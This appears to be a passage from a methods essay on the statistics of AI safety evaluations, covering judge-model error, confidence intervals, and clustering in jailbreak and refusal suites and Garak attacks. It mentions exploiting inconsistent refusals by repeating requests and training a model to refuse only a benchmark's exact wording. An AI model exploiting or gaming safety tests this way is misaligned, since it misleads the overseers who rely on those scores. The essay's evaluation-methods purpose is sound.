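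*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) provides data for comparing judge error and sampling error directly. Eight judges applied the same written rules to the same 900 replies, and the share they labelled as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small judges gave the lowest rates because they labelled many compliant replies as evasive, for instance when a fictional story contained the harmful content. On a second set of 900 replies, one of the three labelled none as compliant, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of the labels because most replies were plain refusals.

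The other five judges still ranged from 12.2% to 24.8% on the first set, a spread of almost 13 points. An ordinary 95% interval around the reference judge's 16.9% is about 5 points wide. However, the 900 replies came from 100 requests, each presented in nine ways. If all nine versions of a request always had the same outcome, the interval would be about 15 points wide. Judge error is much larger than the ordinary interval here, but not necessarily larger than one that accounts for replies to the same request being correlated.

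### When judge error cancels

If a judge has the same *s* and *f* for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*), so the gap shrinks but keeps its direction. Suppose the true unsafe rates in the two-model example are 4% for A and 10% for B, and a judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05 grades both models. On average, A would score 8.4% and B 13.5%, so the 6-point gap would shrink to 5.1 points.

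The judge's error rate may differ between models. If it misread 10% of A's safe replies as unsafe, perhaps because A refuses at length and offers alternatives, but only 1% of B's, A would score 13.2% and B 9.9%, so the less safe model would appear safer. A larger suite makes this kind of false result look more certain. Two models with the same true rate of 2% would score 6.7% and 2.8% if *f* were 5% for one and 1% for the other. In an unpaired comparison, that gap is 1.3 standard errors with 100 items and 13 with 10,000.

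Timm and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 4.6% for one model and less than 3% for the others. Their percentages imply only about eight false positives in total, so this difference is uncertain. But small differences matter for leading models. The published scores of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are 1.67 points apart, and a judge could produce the same gap between two equally safe models if its false-positive rates for them differed by slightly more than 1.67 points.

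Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example of a reversed comparison, though not from a safety test. On MMLU-Pro biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but a judge model put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

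### Correcting the rate with human labels

If *m* is the measured unsafe rate, solving the judge-error formula for the true rate gives

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978. Lee and colleagues apply it to judge models by estimating *s* and *f* from a set of replies that people have also labelled. The squared standard error of the corrected rate is

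[ *m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ ] / (*s* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of replies in the test, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers that people labelled safe and unsafe. The first term is the usual sampling error. The second and third come from uncertainty about *f* and *s*. Dividing by (*s* − *f*)² magnifies everything when the judge is poor.

Suppose the true unsafe rate is 2%, the judge has *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 5%, and the evaluator can obtain 200 human labels.

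| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone on 1,000 replies | 6.7% | 0.8 points |
| Judge corrected with 100 safe and 100 unsafe labelled replies | 2.0% | 2.7 points |
| Judge corrected with 182 safe and 18 unsafe labelled replies | 2.0% | 2.1 points |
| People alone on 200 random replies | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| Prediction-powered inference: people on 200 random replies, judge on all 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.9 points |

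The correction removes the bias but more than triples the standard error when the labels are evenly split. Most of the added uncertainty is about *f*, so labeling more safe replies helps. The third row divides the labels by a rule from Lee and colleagues, but even then the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and use 200 random human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge that is right on 95% of both safe and unsafe replies and has unlimited replies to grade, human labels alone are better whenever the unsafe rate is below about 6%, a range that includes many safety scores.

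*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human-labelled rate and uses the judge to adjust it slightly. If the judge flags a larger share of replies in the whole test than in the labelled sample, the method raises the estimate by part of the difference, and by a smaller part when the judge is less accurate. Lee and colleagues object that the result is biased if the share of unsafe replies differs between the labelled set and the test. An evaluator can avoid this bias by drawing the labelled replies at random from the test. At a 2% unsafe rate, however, 200 random replies would contain only about four unsafe ones, so the evaluator should use small-sample intervals instead of the standard errors in the table.

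A comparison needs human labels for both models. In Fiedler's biology example, applying one set of judge error rates to both models moved the estimated gap from −12.7 to −33.0 points, further from the true gap of +4.8. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model gave +14.9, which had the right sign, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true gap. Fiedler recommends publishing *s* − *f* for each model with an interval, and making weaker claims when *s* − *f* is low or differs between models.

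### The statistical reply

Supporters of error bars can accept all of this. The total uncertainty is at least as large as the sampling error, which evaluators can calculate from data they already have. Leaving it out doesn't reduce errors from inaccurate judges or software bugs. Beyer and colleagues also support calls for error bars, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* includes judges among the sources of uncertainty and argues that the statistical tools already exist.

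A formal test can also account for judge error. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. It converts the limit into the rate the judge would report, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty about *s*, *f* and the test result. Suppose the limit is 5%, the same judge as above scores 10,000 replies, and *s* and *f* are estimated from 100 unsafe and 100 safe labelled replies. A model would then need a measured rate below 5.8% to pass. A model with a true rate of 2% would usually fail, because its measured rate would be about 6.7%. With 1,000 safe labelled replies, the cut-off would rise to 8.0% and the model would usually pass. Judging more replies is of little use until the evaluator knows the false-positive rate well.

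Whether sampling error is the smaller problem therefore depends on the suite. At a true unsafe rate of 2%, the bias from a judge with *f* = 5% exceeds the plain standard error once a suite has about 30 unrelated items. With *f* = 1%, the threshold is about 440 items. Clustering would raise both thresholds. On a small suite with many reworded items, a good judge may well contribute less error than the choice of scenarios.

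Some grading choices have no natural sampling distribution to put into a formula. In Bin Safi's study, a few decisions made after the first round of labelling about how to apply the grading rules raised the share of replies that one judge labelled as non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, with the replies themselves unchanged. An evaluator can show the effect of such choices by scoring the replies under each defensible rule and publishing the range of scores alongside the confidence interval.

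## Whether the items are the target or a sample

A refusal rate of 90% can describe how often a model refuses the requests in a suite, or how often it would refuse similar requests. The estimate is 90% either way, but the uncertainty differs. If the suite's requests are all that matter, a second evaluation could give a different score only because the model's replies vary. If the requests are a sample from a larger population, the score also depends on which requests the evaluator included.

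In their work on mixed models for NIST, Keller and colleagues distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. According to NIST, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without making clear which they mean. NIST asks them to choose between the two according to the purpose of the test.

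### Two standard errors for the same score

With *n* items and *K* runs of each, the two standard errors are

SE²(fixed set) = average Var(ε) / (*nK*)

SE²(population) = Var(*x*) / *n* + average Var(ε) / (*nK*),

where, as in Miller's split, Var(*x*) is the variance between items and Var(ε) is the variance of single replies. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 items ten times each on three models, and all three have a pass rate of 70%.

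| Model | Standard error, fixed set | Standard error, item population | 1,000 replies treated as unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 70 items and always fails 30 | 0 | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Always passes 40 items and passes the other 60 half the time | 1.2 points | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Passes every item with probability 0.7 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

The model in the top row scores exactly 70% on every run, so its score on this suite has no error. But it might pass 65 or 75 of another 100 items from the same population. For the model in the bottom row, all items are equally hard, so new items would provide no more information than extra runs of the old ones. Its score therefore has the same error whether the items are treated as the target or as a sample.

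Counting replies as items, as in the last column, gives a standard error that is too large for the fixed set and too small for the population in the first two rows. With only one run per item, the plain formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points for all three models, which is correct for the population but too large for the fixed set unless every item is equally hard. NIST found this overestimate on GPQA-Diamond, where the plain formula gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than a valid method that used the repeated runs.

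The difference between the top and bottom rows also matters for safety. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can target failures on an identifiable subset of tasks, but not failures that move to different tasks on each run. Attackers can also exploit inconsistent refusals by repeating a request. If a pass means a refusal and each harmful request is sent ten times, the bottom model would give at least one unsafe reply to 97% of the requests, compared with 30% for the top model.

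### The gap between two models

In the two-model example, A and B answered each request once. If both models always give the same reply to the same request, A leads by exactly 6 points on these 100 requests, with a standard error of zero. If each model's chance of refusing is the same for every request, the standard error is 3.6 points, the unpaired figure for unrelated items. The true standard error for this fixed set of requests lies between the two. B's contribution to it is probably nearer the lower end, because B failed every wording of two scenarios and no other request.

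Pairing and clustering don't affect the fixed-set standard error, because both account for chance in which items were drawn. If the items are treated as a sample from a population, the standard error with both adjustments is 5.8 points. It could therefore be certain that A leads on the suite, while the same data give little reason to expect A to lead on other items. NIST notes that two real models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

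For closely related models, it may hardly matter whether the items are treated as the target or a sample. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. The standard error of the gap due to item choice was about a sixth of that due to variation in replies. With one run per task, including item choice would increase the total standard error by only 1.4%. With 36 runs averaged, the two sources would be equal, and including item choice would increase the total by 41%.

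Successive releases from one developer may resemble Wang's training runs, but changes to safety training can affect one kind of request much more than others, as Fable 5.1's results on illegal substances suggest. When the gap between releases varies this much from item to item, the choice of items matters more, and treating them as a sample rather than as the target changes the uncertainty estimate sooner.

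### Repeated runs of one simulated attack

Agent evaluations can have many runs but only one or two scenarios. UK AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that experts build with a chain of weaknesses for the model to exploit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes tests reported in May 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

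Given nine successes in 20 runs, Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly. If the successes fell at random, Mythos Preview would get six or more of them 18% of the time. Also counting leads at least as large by GPT-5.5 gives a p-value of 0.37. Ten runs each are too few to show that Mythos Preview is better even at this one attack. The Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 31% to 83%.

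More runs could settle that question. If both models kept the same success rates over 40 runs each, the p-value would fall to about 0.01. But all 80 runs would still be attempts at "The Last Ones", and a single scenario gives no information about how much the gap varies between scenarios. To generalize to other scenarios, an analyst would have to assume a value for that variation.

Mythos Preview also completed a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its success rates on the two ranges differ by as much as the two models' rates on the first, although with ten runs each this could also be chance. The ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, so UK AISI's results don't directly show how either model would do against a well-defended network, and adding more ranges like these wouldn't change that. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber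 capability advancing?* bases its estimates of capability growth on a suite of narrower cyber tasks.

For some decisions, one scenario is enough. If a government wants to know whether any model can complete the attack in that scenario, a single success proves that one can, and the government doesn't need an error bar.

### Hand-picked items

The main objection to the population reading is that experts write safety items or choose them for a purpose, rather than drawing them at random. Miller himself calls the population hypothetical. Choosing items because an earlier model failed on them would be especially misleading. Suppose testers try 1,000 harmful requests on an old model that has a 10% chance of complying with each, and build a suite from the roughly 100 requests that succeeded. The old model's recorded refusal rate on this suite is 0%. A new model that is no safer would refuse about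 90% of the requests, and so would the old model if the testers ran it again.

Rerunning the old model removes the false improvement only if its failures were random. If it always complies with the same 100 requests, it will score 0% again. A new model that complies with a different 100 of the original 1,000, unrelated to the first, would still score about 90%. The two models are equally safe on the full 1,000 requests, yet their scores on the suite differ by about 90 points, and a population standard error would make this gap look highly significant. The formula can't account for the selection because it uses only the selected items, which contain no information about the requests that the testers discarded.

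A developer does not need to assume that the items are a random sample if it makes claims only about those items. This makes sense when the items matter in their own right, such as when checking whether an updated model still obeys particular jailbreak prompts that have circulated online. Wang accepts treating the items as a fixed set for a driving test with published questions and for important unsolved problems, such as P versus NP. Wang argues that on most benchmarks the evaluator cares about an underlying ability, so it is a mistake to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of items.

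For most safety scores, Wang's argument seems right. People who read a refusal rate want to know how the model will respond to its users, who will rarely send the exact words of a test item. Under the fixed-set reading, a developer could also train a model to refuse the exact wording of the 100 public JailbreakBench requests, and the model would score 100% with a standard error of zero even if it still complied with a rewording of every one.

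The population standard error at least uses the variation between the items that the evaluators chose. If a model's results vary widely across 100 hand-written requests, they would probably also vary widely across the next 100 from the same authors. This standard error is usually best treated as a minimum, since it leaves out errors from biased selection and from kinds of request that the authors never considered. But it can be too large if the suite has a fixed number of items from every policy area. Results will then vary less from one edition to the next than they would with random draws, because no edition can miss an area.

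### When clustering is warranted

Economists also disagree about whether their data are the whole population of interest or a sample of it. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) ask why researchers cluster their standard errors by state but not by gender. In their framework, the choice depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatment. Similar outcomes within a cluster are not a sufficient reason to adjust. If researchers draw people at random from an entire country to estimate an average, they don't need to cluster by state, however much the states differ.

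In a 2017 draft, Abadie and colleagues simulated a case in which clustering the standard errors was unnecessary and made them too large. The population had 10 million members in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the others, so the average effect was zero. They drew 10,000 random samples of about 1% of the population, with members from every cluster, and assigned the treatment individually at random. The plain 95% intervals contained zero in 95% of the samples. The clustered standard errors were about seven times as large, so their intervals contained zero in practically every sample.

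The clustered standard errors would have been correct if the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000. The sample could look the same in both cases, so you can't tell from the data which standard error is right. The draft describes both standard errors as correct "but for different estimands", that is, different target quantities.

In a paired comparison, both models receive every item, so assignment is not clustered. The need for clustering then depends only on whether the claim covers clusters that are missing from the suite. If Anthropic's 16 policy areas are all that its policy covers, clustering by area would overstate the uncertainty, as it would with the subjects in MMLU-Pro. But an area such as illegal substances contains many more scenarios than any suite could include, so a claim about the whole area needs clustering by scenario.

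There are also cases in between, where the items are a sample from a finite population. In the draft's variance formula, the part due to sampling clusters contains the factor (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of the population's clusters that are in the sample. Suppose that models A and B each always give the same reply to the same prompt, that each scenario has only its five wordings, and that the evaluator drew the 20 scenarios at random from a finite list. The standard error of the models' 6-point gap then depends on how many scenarios are on the list.

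| Scenarios that the claim covers | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 in the suite | 0 | |
| 25 | 2.6 points | 2.3 |
| 40 | 4.1 points | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.8 points | 1.0 |

If the full list has 25 scenarios, only five remain untested and A's lead is statistically significant, but if it has 40, the lead is not significant. A developer that has written down every scenario it considers relevant can therefore justify a smaller standard error than one that wants to generalize to anything users might ask. Neither the finite population correction nor the clustered formula removes the bias that arises if the developer picked its 20 scenarios because they had broken an earlier model.

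The correction can be large. Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect of attending college on earnings from 2.6 million US census records that covered every state. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering, 0.0269 with clustering by state, and 0.0035 with their correction. Their method needs both treated and untreated people within each cluster, and a suite meets the equivalent condition when both models answer every item.

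### What published error bars describe

A developer's error bar is hard to use if readers don't know whether it was calculated with the items as the target or as a sample. The ± in Anthropic's 2026 refusal tables is undefined, so it may or may not include uncertainty from the choice of requests. Calling a range a 95% confidence interval doesn't resolve this, because a 95% interval can be calculated either way.

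Anthropic gives more detail for some of its benchmark results, including the label "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". statsforevals quotes this label and objects that it doesn't specify whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals, or whether Anthropic clustered them. Taken literally, the label describes a fixed-set calculation, in which the analyst resamples the runs of each problem but keeps every problem in every resample. The bars then reflect only how much replies to the same problem vary.

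In the example with 100 items and ten runs, resampling within items gives a standard error of zero for the model that always fails the same 30, while resampling whole items gives 4.6 points. Resampling within items also understates the reply noise, because the resamples vary around each item's observed average, which comes from only a few runs. The standard error is about 5% too small with ten runs per item, 29% too small with two, and zero for every model with one.

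Such error bars can be used to check whether a rerun of the same benchmark would give a similar score, but they can't support a claim that one model is generally safer than another. Developers could remove most of the ambiguity by stating in the caption whether they resampled runs, items or whole scenarios, and how many of each there were.

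## How far the items of safety suites repeat one another

A developer who makes claims about requests outside the suite has to account for clusters of items when calculating the standard error. The size of the adjustment depends on how many items each cluster contains and how similar the results are within it. Safety suites vary a lot in both respects. Some consist of prompts written or checked individually, while others contain tens of thousands of items generated from a few hundred templates.

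### The design effect

The *design effect* is the variance of a score with clustering divided by the variance it would have if the items were unrelated. Anglin traces it to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

Suppose a suite has *n* items in clusters of *m*, every item score has variance σ², and any two items in the same cluster have an intraclass correlation of *r*. Two such items have a covariance of *r*σ², and items from different clusters have none. Each item has *m* − 1 partners in its cluster, so there are *n*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance. The variance of the average score is therefore

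[ *n*σ² + *n*(*m* − 1)*r*σ² ] / *n*² = (σ²/*n*) × [ 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* ].

The first factor is the plain variance and the second is the design effect. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the *effective number of items*. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect.

In the two-model example, B gets the same result on all five wordings of every scenario, so its *r* is 1 and the design effect is 5. The 100 requests therefore carry as much information as 20 unrelated ones. The table shows how these numbers would change with a lower *r*.

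| *r* | Design effect for clusters of five | Effective number of items out of 100 | Standard error at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 3.5 points |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 45 | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 6.7 points |

Adding items to a cluster soon stops helping, because a cluster is worth at most 1/*r* unrelated items. At *r* = 0.3, the limit is 3.3 items, however many rewordings the developer writes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same limit to repeated ratings by judge models. On one benchmark, *r* was between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

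Two models can have different values of *r* on the same suite. Model A's *r* is only 0.09, so its 100 requests are equivalent to about 74 independent ones. To compare two models, Kotawala uses the correlation among the item-by-item differences between them. In the example this correlation is 0.64, so the 100 requests are equivalent to 28 independent ones for estimating the gap.

The design effect for a single score can be badly wrong for a comparison. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts from four models. With an *r* of 0.258, the 2,400 answers carry as much information as 407 independent answers. The paper warns that dividing the number of answers by this design effect would correct comparisons between the models in the wrong direction, because all four answered the same prompts.

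### How safety suites create clusters

BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, is the most extreme case. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates, each a short scene with slots for two groups of people, such as Christians and Muslims. Filling in the slots produced 58,492 questions, about 180 per template. The questions come in sets of four. The text contains the answer in two of them but not in the other two, where "unknown" is correct. The templates aren't fully independent either, because most stereotypes are covered by at least two of them.

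In a set of four questions, *r* can be negative. A model that always answers "unknown" passes two questions in every set and fails the other two. It scores 50% whichever sets the evaluator draws, so *r* is −1/3 and the design effect is zero. Parrish and colleagues evaluate the two kinds of context separately, so passes on one kind don't offset failures on the other.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, has 110 base behaviours, each written as four tasks. The four versions have either detailed or open-ended instructions, with or without a hint about which tool to use first. The public test set has 264 of the 440 tasks, equivalent to 66 base behaviours. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.1 points if the tasks are unrelated and 6.2 points if the four versions of each behaviour always have the same result. Andriushchenko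 and colleagues argue that having many tasks lets them measure finer differences between models. That is true of the 110 behaviours, but the other 330 tasks are variants of these and may add much less.

Most items in *SORRY-Bench* are rewordings of other items. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected ten unsafe requests in each of 44 categories, then rewrote each of the 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasive appeals, ciphers and translations. The rewrites added 8,800 items.

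| Suite | Base items | Total items | Items per cluster | Effective number if *r* = 0.1 | If *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 110 behaviours | 440 | 4 | 338 | 232 | 110 |
| SORRY-Bench with rewordings | 440 requests | 9,240 | 21 | 3,080 | 1,320 | 440 |
| BBQ | 325 templates | 58,492 | about 180 | 3,100 | 1,070 | 325 |

BBQ has 133 times as many items as AgentHarm, but if *r* is 1, its effective number of items is only three times as large. The table's figures for BBQ are also somewhat too high because they use the average template size, while the templates range from 8 to 200 questions. Anglin considers the average a reasonable approximation when cluster sizes differ, but an exact calculation gives large clusters more weight because they contain more pairs of items. If half the templates had 8 questions and half had 200, the plain average would be 104 and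 the weighted average 193.

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, contains clusters of similar requests but does not label them. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), its developers wrote 50 requests by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to an uncensored language model and asked for ten more. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another one, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. If these requests formed pairs, AdvBench would contain about 400 distinct requests, and larger groups would mean fewer. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that many of the requests differ only superficially. Yet *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the set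 as 520 distinct behaviours.

Other developers tried to avoid repetition within their suites. *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports that each of its 100 harmful behaviours is unique, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that its 313 prompts are distinct. But 18% of the JailbreakBench behaviours and 10% of the StrongREJECT prompts came from AdvBench, and a further 27% of the JailbreakBench behaviours came from HarmBench and a related competition. Good results on all of these suites therefore partly reflect the same items counted more than once.

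Removing exact repeats between suites doesn't remove near-duplicates within a suite. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five sources, including AdvBench, and dropped those that appeared in more than one source, which left 1,946. That removed 27 prompts, but removing the near-duplicates within AdvBench would have eliminated at least 117, so most of those must still be in the pool.

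Researchers can also introduce clusters into a suite that had none. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) combines the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours with 16 role-play templates, which allows 1,600 prompts. Each prompt belongs to two clusters, one for its behaviour and one for its template. If templates tend to work on either nearly every request or none, the effective sample size is closer to 16 than to 100. Clustering by behaviour alone would miss this correlation, but it is enough if the claim covers only those 16 templates.

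These suites are still in use. The same paper ran all 520 AdvBench and 313 StrongREJECT prompts, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used SORRY-Bench. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) adapts the BBQ format to Bangladesh, with eight questions per template. AgentHarm is still cited, for example in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), though a citation doesn't show that anyone ran it.

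### How alike the results within a cluster are

The make-up of a suite determines *m*, but *r* has to be estimated from results, and most published estimates come from capability tests. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each rule in its source material. Across 30 models, *r* was between 0.87 and 0.91 and the design effect was about 40, so the benchmark was only as precise as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error at a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points. The paper concludes that three leading models are statistically inseparable, but the intervals for their separate scores don't show this, because the effect of a rule that is hard for all three models cancels out when they are compared.

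In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the design effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems with many variants of each template. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Using pilot results on other questions, Qiu predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52 (medians over 20 splits of the data). The measured factor exceeds √10, or about 3.2, the textbook maximum for clusters of ten, because GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates. The 100-template design uses all of them, so the choice of templates adds no error. Qiu's prediction included this finite population correction, and without it the predictions were off by 13% to 21%.

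Clustering can matter less than this. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared four models' research proposals on 200 sets of papers, with six comparisons per set. Resampling whole sets instead of the 1,200 individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, which implies an *r* of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. The ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

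A refusal suite could fall anywhere in this range. Most models probably treat two nearly identical AdvBench prompts the same way, but more substantial rewording can change the result. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) studies small wording changes that make a model refuse a harmless request it had answered, even though the meaning stays the same. Xie and colleagues found that compliance varied significantly across their 20 kinds of rewording. A model might refuse a request in English, comply with it in Tamil, and not understand it in a cipher. Such differences lower the correlation between versions of one request, but they can also raise the correlation between different requests in the same language or cipher.

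Repeated replies to one prompt also form a cluster, and published counts don't always let a reader correct for this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted prompts rather than replies. In one of the four cases, about half of the replies were affected. The share of harmful replies is therefore unknown, as is *r*.

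### Correlated results and changed rankings

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that related prompts can affect the ranking of models. They tested 8 to 14 models on each of four general benchmarks, with about 1,000 to 1,200 prompts per benchmark, and measured how similar each pair of prompts was in its pattern of results across models. Then they shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which keeps its average score but breaks any link between prompts, and measured the similarities again.

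The real similarities differed from the shuffled ones, although the p-values were mixed. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the p-value for average similarity was 0.0009 by one measure and about 0.6 by two others. One of those two measures is the share of models with the same result on both prompts. Shuffling can't change its average, which depends only on the models' overall scores, so its high p-value is uninformative.

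The low p-values don't show that the prompts form clusters or that the plain standard error is too small. Shuffling each model's results separately also removes any tendency for the same prompts to be hard for different models. The test would therefore give a significant result even on a suite of unrelated prompts, as long as some were harder than others for most models. This shared difficulty creates the correlation between models that makes a paired comparison more precise.

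Ailem and colleagues next gave the prompts unequal weights. They grouped prompts by their results, then either kept one representative per group or weighted each prompt by its distance from the representative. Some models moved up or down by as many as five places. With 100,000 sets of random weights, a model's score could change by up to 10 points on three of the benchmarks, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places about half the time.

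The results with random weights are weak evidence about correlation, because random weighting reproduces ordinary sampling error. For a model that scores 80% on 1,200 unrelated items, weights drawn this way would give scores with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 scores would be about 10 points apart. The experiment does show that the top two models on ANLI were practically tied. The changes of up to five places are better evidence that rankings depend on which kinds of prompt are most common in a benchmark. However, keeping only the representatives also shrinks the benchmark, which makes rankings noisier.

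Kotawala found a similar dependence on how the analyst defines clusters. Without clusters, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro were unresolved. The same four were unresolved with random clusters, but all nine were unresolved with clusters of equally difficult questions. The median *r* for the difficulty clusters was only 0.019, but even that gives a large design effect when clusters contain thousands of questions. Grouping questions by difficulty uses the results to define the clusters, which guarantees some similarity within them. Clusters based on how the developers wrote the items avoid this circularity.

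Similar wording explained correlated results only on a news summarization benchmark. On ANLI, the results were not significantly related to the prompts' wording, but they were significantly related to people's explanations of why a model had failed. Several failures, for instance, came from an inability to add numbers. Two harmful requests with no words in common could likewise succeed for the same reason, but software that compares texts would put them in different clusters.

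### Inferring clusters from the prompts

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, propose a method for suites without cluster labels. The researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute in London, convert each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They first checked whether the embeddings form clusters at all, using the Hopkins statistic,

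*H* = Σ*u* / (Σ*u* + Σ*w*),

where each *u* is the distance from a random point to the nearest prompt, and each *w* is the distance from a randomly chosen prompt to its nearest neighbour. If the prompts are scattered at random, the distances are about equal and *H* is near 0.5. If prompts are bunched together, *w* is small and *H* approaches 1.

All 15 sets of prompts had values above 0.6. The four from Garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. The three parts of HarmBench ranged from 0.61 to 0.66, below the 0.71 of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Intent Laundering* instead found more repetition in HarmBench, counting 16% of its prompts as duplicates compared with 3.5% of GSM8K's. The two measures can rank sets differently because a set can have a few near-copies without much bunching overall. Real sentences never spread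 evenly through the space of possible embeddings, so even well-chosen prompts might score above 0.5.

The method then estimates an attack's success rate in five steps:

1. Draw a number of clusters, *S*, from a prior centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. Group the prompts into *S* clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Draw a success rate for each cluster, starting from a uniform prior and using the results of all its prompts.
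4. Average the *S* rates, giving every cluster equal weight.
5. Weight this average by how well the grouping explains the observed results, and repeat the process 10,000 times.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, on the four Garak sets, which have between 36 and 64 prompts, and ran every prompt 25 times. The number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of inferred clusters. An analysis that treats all prompts as independent would overcount the independent prompts by that factor if prompts in the same cluster had identical underlying success rates (*r* = 1), and by less if those rates differed.

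The method also predicted results on held-out prompts better than analyses that didn't use clusters, reducing the average error by 4% to 73%. But the researchers split the data so that the same human-labelled clusters appeared in every part. The test therefore shows that prompts with similar wording tend to have similar success rates, but not how well the method would predict a new kind of attack or whether its intervals have the right coverage.

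### Why the corrected intervals are narrower

Accounting for clusters usually widens an interval, but many of this method's intervals are narrower than the plain ones. The table shows estimated success rates for two of the four attacks. ANSI attacks try to make a model output control codes that could disrupt other software, and Repeat attacks ask it to repeat a word forever.

| Attack and model | Plain average | Separate rate for each prompt | Inferred clusters | Clusters labelled by people |
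|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI, Mamba | 31% (22 to 40) | 32% (31 to 32) | 26% (24 to 28) | 20% (20 to 20) |
| ANSI, Pythia | 21% (13 to 28) | 23% (23 to 24) | 24% (24 to 24) | 23% (23 to 24) |
| Repeat, Mamba | 59% (54 to 65) | 59% (59 to 59) | 58% (56 to 60) | 59% (58 to 59) |
| Repeat, Pythia | 70% (65 to 75) | 70% (69 to 71) | 67% (64 to 69) | 70% (68 to 72) |

The second column of results comes from a Bayesian analysis without clusters, and its intervals are also very narrow, so clustering can't be the reason for the narrowness. Both Bayesian analyses estimate results for only the prompts or clusters tested, and 25 runs of each prompt leave little uncertainty about those. The plain interval treats the prompts as a sample from a larger set, so it isn't a fair comparison.

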